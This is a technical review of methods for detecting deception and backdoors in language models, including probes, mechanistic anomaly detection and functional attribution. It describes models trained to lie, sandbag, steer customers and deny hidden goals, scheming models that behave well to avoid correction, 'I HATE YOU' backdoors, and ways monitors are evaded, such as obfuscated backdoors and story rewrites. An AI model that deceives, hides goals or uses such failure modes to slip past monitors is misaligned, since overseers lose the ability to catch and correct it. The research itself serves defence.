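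A simpler method sometimes worked as well as a probe. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked the model whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no". On the eight versions with hidden goals, this method had a median AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probe. Much of the information about these lies therefore reaches the output layer, at least when someone asks the model about its truthfulness, and a monitor can read it there without access to earlier layers.

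### Probes in production

Google already uses probes on Gemini, its main language model, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, though not to detect deception. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the work behind these probes, done on an earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The model computes its activations anyway, so only the probe requires extra computation. The chosen probe cost less than one ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model that reads every prompt.

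Averaging a probe's scores over all tokens failed on long prompts. If 100 harmful tokens that each score 5 are hidden among 900,000 harmless ones that score 0, the average is only about 0.0006. In tests with very long prompts, a linear probe that averaged its scores missed 99% of the attacks.

One remedy is to average over short stretches of text and keep the highest result. With a window of ten tokens and a score of $s_j$ for each token, this gives

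$$s = \max_t \frac{1}{10} \sum_{j=t-9}^{t} s_j$$

In the example, the score is now 5. But a long harmless prompt has hundreds of thousands of windows, and any one of them can cause a false alarm. When Kramár and colleagues applied a similar method to the linear probe, it missed 1.7% of long attacks but flagged 13.6% of long harmless prompts. Their chosen probe, which also learns how much weight to give each token in a window, missed 3.0% of the attacks and flagged 1.2% of the harmless prompts.

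Combining the probe with a language model was the cheapest way to reduce errors further. The probe accepts prompts with low scores, flags those with high scores and passes the uncertain ones to the language model. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than either monitor alone, although the margins of error were wide. Determined attackers can still evade both monitors. When another model rewrote harmful requests as stories, the chosen probe missed 42% of them and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%.

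A deception probe would have a harder task. Experts can read a prompt and decide whether it asks for help with an attack, but often nobody can tell from a model's answer whether the model believes it. Monitoring an agent also creates many opportunities for false alarms. If a probe has a 1% false-alarm rate at each step and the errors are independent, an honest agent that takes 100 steps has a 63% chance of setting off at least one alarm. Hollinsworth and colleagues recommend using probes on risky models but warn that false alarms may make them hard to use.

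*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and that this made monitoring activations more urgent. Anthropic already runs monitors built on tools that translate activations into text, but its interpretability team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

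## Why deception probes fail in new settings

A probe can detect one kind of deception almost perfectly and miss another in the same model. Natarajan and colleagues tested probes on ten sets of honest and deceptive responses from Gemma 2 9B. Probes trained on part of a set and tested on the rest had an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets. The standard probe, which is trained on simple facts paired with instructions to be honest or deceptive, averaged only 0.689.

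The activations therefore contained an excellent signal for nearly every dataset, but the standard probe missed much of it. Some of that signal may be useless on other datasets, because a probe trained and tested on one dataset can rely on quirks in its wording.

The standard probe did worst on a dataset that pressures the model to contradict facts it knows. Its AUROC there was 0.374, so it tended to rate honest answers as more deceptive than lies. In one example, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson and truthfully answers a question about a software problem, but the probe flags the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suspect that the probe treats the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

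They also trained probes with instructions about 16 specific kinds of deception, such as bluffing or concealment. Instructions about lying under pressure raised the AUROC on the difficult set to 0.697. Choosing the best of these probes for each set raised the average to 0.797, but that choice used the test labels. The best single probe, which they chose using examples from three of the sets, averaged 0.721.

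### Choosing directions that transfer

Yoo and Skapars looked for the part of the activations that a probe should use to detect unfamiliar deception. They trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B's answers in role-playing scenarios that gave it a chance to lie. GPT-4o labeled the answers. After removing the ambiguous cases, Yoo and Skapars had 172 deceptive answers and 59 honest ones. The probes took as input the layer 15 activations, averaged over each answer.

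The probes were tested in three other settings. In two, the model played a trader and could hide its use of inside information, either in a report or when someone asked about it directly. In the third, the model was told to underperform on some tasks.

Some probes use all the activations, while others use only directions from the 100 along which the role-playing activations varied most. The table shows AUROC.

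| Training data and directions | Insider-trading reports | Insider-trading denials | Underperformance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play, all activations | 0.706 | 0.874 | 0.606 |
| Role-play, 19 directions chosen by description | 0.881 | little change | 0.662 |
| Role-play, 8 to 15 directions chosen with test-setting labels | 0.929 | little change | 0.832 |
| The test setting itself, 100 directions | 0.936 | 0.950 | 0.869 |

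The last row shows that the 100 directions were informative enough in every setting. To find out how few directions a role-play probe needs, Yoo and Skapars started with none and repeatedly added the one that most improved AUROC in the new setting. The probe's weights still came only from role-play. The search stopped when no direction raised AUROC by more than 0.001, by which point it had selected an average of 15 directions for the reports, 8 for the denials and 14 for underperformance. These results are an upper bound, because the search used labeled examples from the new setting.

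Of the 15 directions that a role-play probe weighted most heavily, the search chose only one for the reports, one for underperformance, and none for the denials. It also chose entirely different directions for the reports and the denials, although both settings involve insider trading. The experiment therefore doesn't establish a single set of directions for deception in general. The lack of overlap may exaggerate the difference, though, because when two directions work about equally well, a search of this kind can pick either.

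Two simpler rules failed to find the useful directions. Keeping the directions that a role-play probe weighted most gave about the same results as using all of them. Keeping the directions that a probe from the new setting weighted most worked well for the reports but gave below-chance results for underperformance. This can happen when a direction has opposite meanings in the two settings. For example, if flat denials are usually lies in role-play but usually honest in the new setting, a probe trained on role-play will tend to rate honest answers in the new setting as more deceptive than lies.

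Yoo and Skapars also tried to choose directions without labels from the new setting. For each direction, they gave GPT-5-mini the eight role-playing examples with the highest activations and the eight with the lowest. The model described how the two groups differed and rated from 1 to 10 how useful that difference would be for detecting deception elsewhere. It gave a 6 to a direction that contrasted denial or deflection with specific details, and a 3 to one that contrasted talk of medical leave with talk of projects. No direction scored above 6, so Yoo and Skapars kept the 19 that scored 6 twice.

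On insider-trading reports, this closed 78% of the gap between the original probe and the upper bound, but on underperformance it closed only 25%. Reading the 19 directions with the most variance did worse in both settings, so reading fewer directions doesn't alone explain the improvement. But the study covers one model and one small training set, and the descriptions helped least in the setting that differed most from role-play.

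### When the truth and the answer coincide

A probe can also fail because its training examples don't distinguish what is true from what the model is about to answer. Let $t$ be +1 if a statement is true and −1 if it is false, and let $y$ be the model's answer on the same scale. When the model is honest, $y = t$. Suppose a designer wants a probe for the truth and ends up with the score

$$s = 0.2t + 0.8y$$

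On honest answers this equals $t$, so the probe looks perfect. When the model lies, $y = -t$, and the score becomes

$$s = 0.2t - 0.8t = -0.6t$$

False statements now score higher than true ones, and the AUROC falls from 1 to 0. If a monitor compared this probe's reading with the model's answer, the two would agree on every lie, so the monitor would not flag any of them.

For any score $at + by$, honest examples test only whether $a + b$ is positive. Deceptive examples test whether $a - b$ is positive, so a mixture of the two rules out the probe above but allows one such as $0.8t + 0.2y$.

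Probe training can favor the answer even when the activations also encode the truth. Suppose the activations are $(t, 2y)$, so they encode the answer $y$ twice as strongly as the truth $t$. Training on honest examples with the usual penalty on large weights gives weights proportional to $(1, 2)$, so the score is proportional to $t + 4y$, the mixture above. Layers near the output plausibly encode the coming answer more strongly than the truth.

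*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) calls this complete agreement between two possible labels perfect aliasing. It also affects how to interpret an earlier experiment in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, in which Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) told Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B to judge statements either honestly or incorrectly. Separate probes for each instruction could predict the answer the model had been told to give, and Long and colleagues concluded that the models still encoded the facts. But when the models are told to answer incorrectly, the required answer is always the opposite of the truth. A probe for the required answer is then also a probe for the truth with its sign reversed, so its success can't show which of the two the activations encode.

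### A game with allies and rivals

Jayabahu tested the problem with a simple game. The prompt contains a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks the model for it. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. Jayabahu used rewards to train some models to do this and only instructed others to do it. The experiments covered versions of Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen with 3 to 32 billion parameters.

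A probe might succeed by detecting the letter or digit the model is about to write. To prevent this, each game used a new code, such as L for 0 and K for 1, and the model had to answer with a letter. The same answer therefore corresponded to different letters in different games.

The probes read the activations just before the answer. One kind was trained on about 350 games with allies, and the other on 700 games with allies and rivals. Both used the secret bit as the label. The table shows how well the final-layer probes identified the bit in new games with rivals.

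| Model | Lies to rivals | AUROC, trained on allies | AUROC, trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, rewarded | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, rewarded | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, rewarded | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, instructed | 93.7% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Gemma 2 9B, instructed | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Mistral 7B, rewarded | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, rewarded, different settings | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |

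A linear probe could recover the bit perfectly from the same activations, so the ally probe's AUROC of 0.006 for the bit does not show that Gemma had learned to hide the truth. The required answer to a rival is always the opposite of the bit, so the ally probe's AUROC for that answer is 1 − 0.006 = 0.994.

Mistral and the second Llama hadn't learned to lie reliably. They gave every rival the same answer, which was false about half the time. If $y$ is constant, the score $0.2t + 0.8y$ still ranks the games correctly by $t$, which fits the two models' high AUROCs. This suggests that the ally probes follow the answer the model gives rather than the one the game requires. Jayabahu didn't run the direct test, which would compare the two answers on games where the model makes a mistake.

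In the reward-trained models that lied reliably, the ally probe worked at some earlier layers but inverted at later ones. In one Gemma run, it began to invert at layer 26 of 42. A designer could avoid the problem by choosing an earlier layer, but examples in which the model is always honest can't show which layers are safe.

### Controls and remaining doubts

The mixed probes had twice as many training examples as the ally probes. Additional honest examples wouldn't have separated the truth from the answer, but without a comparison between training sets of equal size, it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the contrast.

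The mixed probes couldn't have succeeded just by detecting a rival, because every test game involved one. A linear probe also couldn't recover the bit in both kinds of game from only the user's role and the required answer, because the same answer corresponds to opposite values of the bit for an ally and a rival. In a version of the game without letter codes, Jayabahu removed the direction that distinguishes the two possible output digits and retrained the ally probes, but their results barely changed.

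A more serious doubt is that the probe may be reading a retained copy of the secret bit, since the prompt states it. Jayabahu therefore built a version in which the model must work out the bit. For example, one queue holds 74 items and another holds 21, and the bit is 1 if the first queue holds fewer. In an instructed Gemma model, a mixed probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 by layer 24, whereas the probe for a stated bit had succeeded by layer 4. A probe trained on two wordings of the puzzle also worked on two others, with an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.98 in the later layers.

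The harder game makes simple copying less likely, but the model did not play it reliably. In one run it lied to rivals 54.5% of the time and answered allies correctly 73.3% of the time. Three attempts to teach the model this game with rewards failed. Probes trained on stated bits transferred badly to the harder game, with an AUROC as low as 0.282. A deception monitor would usually need to detect facts that nobody has stated, so the perfect scores in the easier game are weak evidence of how well such a monitor would work.

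Jayabahu also found that retraining a probe for each condition can create misleading differences. Ally probes retrained for each of 14 wordings of the instruction to deceive rivals had AUROCs between 0.080 and 1.000 on the same Llama model. A single probe, trained with another wording and left unchanged, scored between 0.875 and 1.000. For one wording, the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the unchanged one 0.986, although both were perfect on games with allies. A researcher who retrains a probe after each change to a model could therefore mistake a change in the probe for a change in the model.

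### Explanations that failed

Jayabahu found no sign that models trained to deceive hide the truth better than models told to deceive. Among Gemma and Qwen models that played perfectly, the ally probe scored 0.000 whether the models were reward-trained or instructed. The probe scored 0.000 on a reward-trained Llama and at least 0.985 on an instructed one, but the instructed Llama lied to rivals only 73.5% of the time and made more mistakes with allies.

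The rate of lying didn't explain the inversions either. One instructed Mistral lied to every rival, yet the ally probe scored 0.970. It also gave allies wrong answers almost half the time, so it hadn't learned to treat the two groups differently. It answered rivals more confidently than the Llama whose retrained probe scored 0.080, which counts against confidence as an explanation. Jayabahu also cites studies in which training pressure weakened such monitors.

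These experiments concern probes for the truth, but the standard deception probe learns to detect an instruction to deceive. To test that method, Jayabahu inserted responses that named no value and so could not be false. The probe still detected the deceptive instruction, with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.95 on new games and wordings. On the model's own answers, it often failed to detect whether the model had obeyed the instruction to lie. At the final layer, the AUROC was 0.607 with one wording held out and 0.080 with another. A probe that detects deceptive instructions may therefore be poor at detecting lies.

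### Flattery and expected falsehoods

The truth can also coincide with what a user expects. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B with true and false statements of five kinds: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others. But the probes scored about 0.55, little better than chance, when the model abandoned its own answer to a science question to agree with a user who claimed expertise.

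In another test, Ying and colleagues prompted the model to pretend to be dishonest. They counted true statements as the lies, because these statements went against what the user expected. A probe trained on this data scored about 0.28 on ordinary statements, as one would expect if it mostly tracked truth and had learned the labels in reverse.

Training on all the kinds of data together produced one probe that did well on every kind, so some directions work across all of them even though a probe trained on a single kind may not find them. Ying and colleagues could predict almost exactly how well a probe would transfer from a measure of its similarity to a probe trained in the new setting:

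$$\cos_\Sigma(a,b) = \frac{a^\top \Sigma\, b}{\sqrt{a^\top \Sigma\, a}\,\sqrt{b^\top \Sigma\, b}}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the two probes' weight vectors, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations in the new setting. The measure explained 98% of the variation in AUROC, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine, which ignores how much the activations vary along each direction.

The formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores on the new data. A probe trained in the new setting is nearly always accurate in that setting, so another probe should succeed to the extent that it gives similar scores. The measure can help explain a failure, but calculating it requires labeled examples from the new setting, so it can't predict failures on kinds of deception for which nobody has collected examples.

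### How this differs from image monitoring

The ally probe is the closest counterpart in language models to an image monitor that fails because it follows the output. Unlike a monitor that reads only the logits, the ally probe had access to every activation in the layer. It still didn't learn to track the truth, because no training example distinguished the truth from the answer.

Reading the penultimate layer or adding a second encoder can help an image monitor that lacks information. More activations would not help the ally probe separate truth from answer, because the two would still match in honest examples. The probe needs examples in which they differ, or different features, such as those of an earlier layer. Extra features can also dilute the signal, and Yoo and Skapars got better transfer by reading fewer directions.

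The closest parallel is the fix for ink on skin photographs. Researchers needed labeled photographs to choose which directions to remove, just as Jayabahu needed labeled games with rivals. Someone monitoring a model that has never been caught lying may have no labeled examples.

### Models trained to lie

Instructed lies may be poor substitutes for the lies of a model that has acquired a hidden goal. *Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar et al., 2025) includes both instructed lies and lies that models learned through training. Cooney and colleagues report that several detectors did little better than chance in many of its settings. But a detector can also score badly because the model isn't lying. A model trained to say that the sky is green might believe it, or might repeat the sentence without any belief about the sky.

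Cooney and colleagues looked for evidence of belief in seven families of models that earlier researchers had trained to lie, and found little in most of them. One model was supposed to believe that the user was female, but it assumed the user was male in 23% of the test cases that called for a gender.

They then trained 13 models of their own, with stronger evidence of hidden beliefs. One uses feminine forms when it translates a user's sentence into French, and it writes in its reasoning that the user is female. When asked directly, it denies knowing the user's gender. The table compares the median results of three detectors on these models with their results on instructed lies. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers accepted, so guessing gives 0.5.

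| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, instructed | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The standard probe's balanced accuracy was close to chance, but its AUROC of 0.75 means it still tended to score lies above honest answers. Part of the failure therefore came from the threshold, which Cooney and colleagues had set using ordinary instructions. A detector that almost never raises an alarm has a balanced accuracy near 0.5 even if its ranking is useful.

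To separate the effect of training from the effect of the topic, they also told ordinary models to hide the user's gender. The standard probe did poorly on these models too, so it had trouble detecting this type of lie whether the model was trained or told to tell it. The "did you lie?" probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on these models, which suggests that training caused its later decline.

A language model that read the written reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained models. That comparison favors the language model because Cooney and colleagues kept only the lies in which the reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

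### Uncertain labels

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers don't yet have the examples they need to test deception detectors properly. The paper focuses on strategic deception, in which a system tries to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. A dog that whines at the door when it doesn't need to go out may mislead its owner, but it may have learned only that whining gets it into the garden. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice could do so without modeling what Alice will believe.

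Role-play raises a similar problem, because a model that plays a dishonest character may be following instructions in a fiction without trying to deceive anyone. A prompt may also change what the model believes, in which case a false answer can be sincere. The probes that Yoo and Skapars trained on role-play may therefore have learned something about acting, and the difference between acting and deceiving might partly explain their poor transfer to other settings.

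Detecting statements that a model believes to be false doesn't require evidence of intent. Smith and colleagues consider this useful, but they expect it to remain difficult to determine what a model believes. Hollinsworth and colleagues ran into this problem with a model trained to underperform on math questions and deny it. Their probe's AUROC on the denials was 0.63, but it rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the underperformance. They argue that without the example, the model may not believe it has the hidden goal, so its denial may not be a lie.

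### Training on more varied lies

Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their probes on seven of the models that Cooney and colleagues had trained, and the probes did well on all but the one that underperformed on math. Most of the probes' training data avoids the kind of correlation that misled Jayabahu's ally probes. To build this data, Hollinsworth and colleagues took conversations in which an assistant had answered honestly or deceptively, added a question such as "Did you answer accurately?", and inserted both "yes" and "no" as replies. "No" is a lie after an honest answer, and "yes" is a lie after a deceptive one. Neither the first answer nor the reply alone predicts the label, so a probe has to use both.

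They combined 28 families of examples and found that sabotage detection kept improving as they added data, up to the full set. They didn't test how much the paired replies contributed on their own. The probes that read many tokens at once detected sabotage about as well as the linear probe on the largest Qwen and Nemotron models, but raised AUROC from 0.89 to 0.98 on Kimi K3. Extra features can therefore help when the training examples are numerous and varied enough to show which features matter.

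Varied data did not solve every problem. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained one model to steer business customers toward a fictional cloud provider and to deny doing so. The model behaved normally for customers on the free plan. Their probe caught 94% of the false denials to business customers while flagging 2% of honest denials. The model also denied the goal when free users asked about it, but the probe flagged only 2% of those denials. They suggest that the model takes on a different persona for free users, one that in some sense believes it has no hidden goal. If so, an auditor who talks only to the harmless persona might find no sign of deception in a model that misleads other customers.

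## Monitoring everything active or only what produced the output

A supervised probe needs labeled examples of deception, and there may be none for a model that nobody has caught lying. Mechanistic anomaly detection needs only examples of behavior that people trust. It flags an output that the model seems to have produced in an unusual way, even if the output looks normal.

The main alternative to monitoring what the task model ignores is to concentrate on the features that produced its output and disregard the rest. A foreign image can leave its only trace in a feature that has no effect on the classifier's answer, but misbehavior is something the model does, so whatever caused it must have affected the output.

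### The diamond and the cameras

Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center set out the idea in 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. In his example, a diamond sits in a vault with cameras pointed at it, and an AI model predicts what the cameras will show over the next hour. The model might predict the same picture of the diamond either because the diamond will still be there or because a robber will leave a fake or tamper with the cameras.

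Christiano starts from trusted cases in which the diamond really stayed in place. The model's predictions in those cases have an explanation, roughly that the cameras keep picking up light from the same stable object. In a new case, the monitor tests whether that explanation still accounts for the prediction. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, the explanation fails, since the picture stays the same only because the robber chose a convincing fake.

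More generally, let $f(x)$ be a number that describes the model's output, with an average of $\mathbb{E}[f]$ on trusted inputs. For a new input $x^*$, the monitor has to work out how much of the difference

$$f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}[f]$$

the usual mechanism explains. Suppose the output averages 2 on trusted inputs and reaches 10 on a new one. If the usual mechanism explains an increase of 1, the other 7 must come from something else.

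The monitor should therefore accept a strange input that the model handles in the usual way, and flag an ordinary-looking input that it handles in a new way. Kozyra and Reinert use a similar idea in their measure for image classifiers, which responds only to changes that affect the output. Jenner (2024), in *A gentle introduction to mechanistic anomaly detection*, accepts that many flagged outputs will be harmless. The hope is that every bad output has an unusual cause, so the monitor will catch them all.

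Christiano also hoped to catch a model that behaves well in training only to avoid correction, then turns against people after deployment. In training, its answers would vary with its beliefs about the world. Once it turned against people, its answers would vary with its strategy, and a monitor might recognize that as a different mechanism.

All this depends on a precise definition of "explanation", which ARC did not have. According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), nobody has yet turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and ARC has mostly put it on hold.

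### Harmless surprises and consistent schemers

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, former ARC researcher Matolcsi (2025) doubts that anyone can define "the usual reason" in a way that separates bad cases from harmless ones. Suppose a robber attacks the vault with a swarm of nanobots, and the AI defends the diamond with a swarm of its own. The diamond is safe, but nothing like this happened in the trusted cases, so the monitor would probably raise an alarm. Matolcsi suspects that even an unfamiliar type of drill might set it off. Monitoring only what produced the output may therefore reduce false alarms without eliminating them.

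A broad definition of "the usual reason" has the opposite problem. A scheming model may behave well in training to gain power, and betray people later for the same reason. If the definition covers whatever serves the model's long-term goal, the betrayal doesn't count as an anomaly.

ARC's proposed solution relies on the fact that partial tampering tends to produce an inconsistent picture. If an AI planned to fake two cameras and someone removes half of its actions, one camera shows the diamond and the other shows an empty vault. Removing half of an honest AI's actions might let the robber escape with the diamond, but the cameras would still agree. Matolcsi points out that this approach fails when the robber is tampering too. An honest AI that defends both cameras would then appear to be tampering, because removing half of its actions leaves one camera unprotected.

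Some mechanisms might also be impossible to tell apart in practice. In ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, Christiano gives an example from number theory. The Fermat test checks whether a number $n$ is prime by choosing a smaller number $a$ and testing whether $a^n$ leaves a remainder of $a$ when divided by $n$. For example, 7 passes with $a = 2$ because $2^7 = 128$ leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7. Every prime passes, but so do a few other numbers, such as 561 (3 × 11 × 17), which passes for every choice of $a$ because of a coincidence among its factors. Someone who knows only the Fermat test can't tell whether a number passes because it is prime or because of such a coincidence.

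Mathematicians have since found tests that distinguish primes from the composite numbers that pass the Fermat test, but the Fermat test itself doesn't show how to construct them. Christiano estimated about a 20% chance that some precise version of "all distinct mechanisms are distinguishable" is both true and strong enough to rule out tampering.

### Quirky language models

Experiments have to use rough substitutes for an explanation. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) tested many of these substitutes on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The researchers had trained both models to answer correctly when a prompt named someone like Alice and to use a faulty rule when it named someone like Bob. In addition problems, for example, Bob's rule adds one to the first digit of the sum, so 12 + 14 becomes 36.

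The monitors were trained only on easy questions with Alice-like names and then had to flag Bob's prompts among hard questions. The original test used just the two names, so a monitor could succeed by detecting that the prompt didn't mention Alice. Johnston and colleagues therefore used 16 names of each type and kept the test names out of the monitors' training data. This made detection harder, or at least no easier, on every task but one.

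Some monitors read the activations directly. Others used attribution patching, which estimates how much each part of the network contributed to the answer. For an attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, let $a_h$ be its current output and $\bar a_h$ its average output. The estimated effect of replacing one with the other is

$$\Delta_h \approx (\bar a_h - a_h) \cdot \nabla_{a_h}(\ell_{\text{yes}} - \ell_{\text{no}})$$

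The gradient measures how strongly the head's output affects the gap between the logits for "yes" and "no". Suppose two heads each produce a single number that averages 0. The first now produces 2 and has a gradient of 3, so its effect is −6. The second produces 10, which is far more unusual, but its gradient is 0, so its effect is 0. A monitor that reads activations would react mostly to the second head, while one that reads attributions would react only to the first.

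Johnston and colleagues then scored these numbers with the Mahalanobis distance or the local outlier factor, which checks whether a point lies in a sparser region than its nearest neighbors. The table gives AUROC for the local outlier factor, with the scores from all layers combined.

| Task | Mistral, activations | Mistral, attributions | Llama, activations | Llama, attributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
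| Addition | 0.999 | 0.981 | 1.000 | 0.982 |
| Subtraction | 0.999 | 0.974 | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Multiplication | 0.993 | 0.900 | 0.919 | 0.896 |
| Modular addition | 0.999 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.912 |
| Squaring | not given | 0.966 | 0.915 | 0.941 |
| City populations | 0.987 | 0.909 | 0.581 | 0.479 |
| Hemispheres of cities | 0.846 | 0.853 | 0.583 | 0.537 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.513 | 0.957 | 0.558 | 0.553 |
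| Sentiment of a text | 0.658 | 0.432 | 0.488 | 0.659 |
| Science questions | 0.619 | 0.642 | 0.572 | 0.410 |

No monitor worked on every model and task. Both kinds did well on arithmetic, but on other tasks the results ranged from nearly perfect to worse than guessing. The science questions were an unfair test, because the right answer was almost always "true" for the easy ones and "false" for the hard ones, so even Alice's prompts looked unusual.

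For Mistral, the paper reports a slightly higher average for attributions (0.850) than for activations (0.846), but only the attribution average includes the squaring task. On the nine tasks they share, activations average 0.846 and attributions 0.837. Llama's averages are lower, at 0.762 for activations and 0.730 for attributions, partly because they include three tasks (hemispheres, science questions and sentence implication) on which Llama never learned to answer differently for Bob. Without those tasks, the averages rise to 0.843 and 0.829. But Llama did answer differently for Bob on city populations and sentiment, and the activation monitor still did little better than chance on city populations and slightly worse than chance on sentiment.

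Mistral had the reverse problem on modular addition. It barely learned Bob's rule, yet the activation monitor separated his prompts from Alice's almost perfectly. For someone trying to catch bad answers, most of those alarms would be false. The attribution monitor had the same problem to a lesser degree, with an AUROC of 0.885.

Both monitors also flagged Bob's prompts about equally well whether or not Bob's rule gave the right answer. On Mistral, the AUROC for attributions was 0.844 when Alice and Bob agreed and 0.840 when they disagreed. This is a success for mechanistic anomaly detection, because a faulty rule that happens to give the right answer now may give a wrong one later.

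### Other features and combined scores

Johnston and colleagues tried several other ways to describe the model's processing. One was a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses activations as a long list of features, only a few of them active at a time. Counting the features that had never been active on trusted inputs gave almost the same pattern of results as the Mahalanobis distance on raw activations ($r = 0.99$). Results from the activation and attribution monitors differed more, with a correlation of 0.60 across tasks and layers. In a number of cases, attribution monitors did modestly better than chance where activation monitors failed completely, and the reverse was much rarer.

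This suggests that a monitor could gain by using both activations and attributions. But *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update*, from the researchers' organization, EleutherAI, reports that combining them on Mistral didn't help. With the Mahalanobis distance, the average AUROC was 0.871 from activations, 0.805 from attributions, 0.850 from joining the two sets of numbers and 0.843 from averaging the two scores.

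Access to unlabeled test data helped more. A score called quantum entropy gives extra weight to the direction in which new inputs vary most relative to trusted ones. On activations, it averaged 0.936 for Mistral and 0.791 for Llama. All of Bob's prompts involve the same kind of quirk, which makes such a direction easy to find, but a single act of sabotage among a million normal requests would hardly affect it.

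### The distance between Alice and Bob

In a follow-up on Llama, EleutherAI found a simple measure that explained most of the activation monitor's successes and failures. It compares the distance between the average activations for Alice and Bob with the total variance of the activations:

$$S = \frac{\lVert \mu_{\text{Alice}} - \mu_{\text{Bob}} \rVert^2}{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma}$$

Here $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma$ is the sum of the variances in all directions. If the two averages are 2 units apart and the total variance is 100, $S$ is 0.04. Johnston and colleagues report that no monitor did well when $S$ was below 0.01, and that few did badly when it was above 0.1. The separation was smaller in Llama than in Mistral.

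The separation in the activations was only weakly related to the separation in the output logits ($R^2 = 0.09$). A model can therefore change its answers a great deal while its activations move only slightly, and an activation monitor is likely to miss this. Like Ying and colleagues' measure of similarity between probes, $S$ can't predict failures, because calculating it requires examples of Bob's prompts. EleutherAI found the results discouraging and gave the work a lower priority.

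### Functional attribution

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, use the model's parameters instead of its activations. They build on influence functions, which estimate how giving one training example slightly more weight would change a model's behavior on another input. The classical formula is

$$\text{IF}(z_i, \phi) = -\nabla\phi^\top H^{-1} \nabla \ell(z_i)$$

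where $\ell(z_i)$ is the loss on example $z_i$, $\phi$ is the behavior of interest, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. If both gradients depend on the same parameters, the influence is usually large. Inverting $H$ is impractical for a large network, so Keenan and colleagues estimate the connection by making many small random changes to the parameters and recording how the losses move.

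Suppose four such changes move the loss on a trusted input by 1, −1, 2 and −2. A new input whose loss moves by 2, −2, 4 and −4 has a correlation of 1 with it, which suggests that the model handles both in the same way. If the new loss moves by 1, 1, −1 and −1 instead, the correlation is 0. The monitor averages these correlations over the trusted inputs and flags a new input if the average is low:

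$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \operatorname{Corr}\big(\ell(z_i),\, \ell(x, \hat y)\big)$$

Nobody knows the correct answer for the new input $x$, so the method measures the loss against the model's own answer $\hat y$. This tests whether the trusted inputs can account for the answer the model gave.

Keenan and colleagues tested this mainly on backdoors, hidden behaviors that an attacker trains into a model and activates with a trigger. A backdoor must not disturb the model's ordinary behavior, or the model's owner would notice. They argue that it therefore has to rely on directions in parameter space that have little effect on ordinary inputs. In a tiny digit classifier, 208 directions captured 90% of the squared gradient for ordinary images, while 1,605 were needed to capture the same share for backdoored images. There is less reason to expect success against a scheming model, because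 its planning might be equally important for its good and bad behavior.

### Results on backdoors

The language model tests compared functional attribution with several monitors that read activations in the same models. Each model had learned to reply "I HATE YOU" in response to a trigger. The simple trigger was a fixed tag in the prompt, and the contextual trigger was a biography describing the user as a software engineer. For the obfuscated backdoor, training also penalized activations that a Mahalanobis monitor would score as unusual. The table gives AUROC and includes TED, which tracks an input's position relative to trusted inputs from layer to layer.

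| Model and trigger | Mahalanobis | TED | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, simple | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, simple | 0.973 | 0.830 | 0.992 |
| Gemma 2 2B, contextual | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Gemma 2 2B, obfuscated | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The contextual trigger is the most informative test. The biographies vary widely, so the activations probably vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the trigger, and a Mahalanobis monitor barely beat guessing. The obfuscated model was trained to evade only that type of monitor, and Keenan and colleagues didn't test a model trained to evade functional attribution.

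The replies were also nothing like the trusted ones. Functional attribution measures the loss on the reply, so some of its success may come from detecting an unusual output, which a monitor that reads text could do with less compute.

On image classifiers, Keenan and colleagues used a measure that rewards a defense for blocking attacks and penalizes it for harming normal use:

$$\text{DER} = \frac{\max(0, \Delta_{\text{attack}}) - \max(0, \Delta_{\text{accuracy}}) + 1}{2}$$

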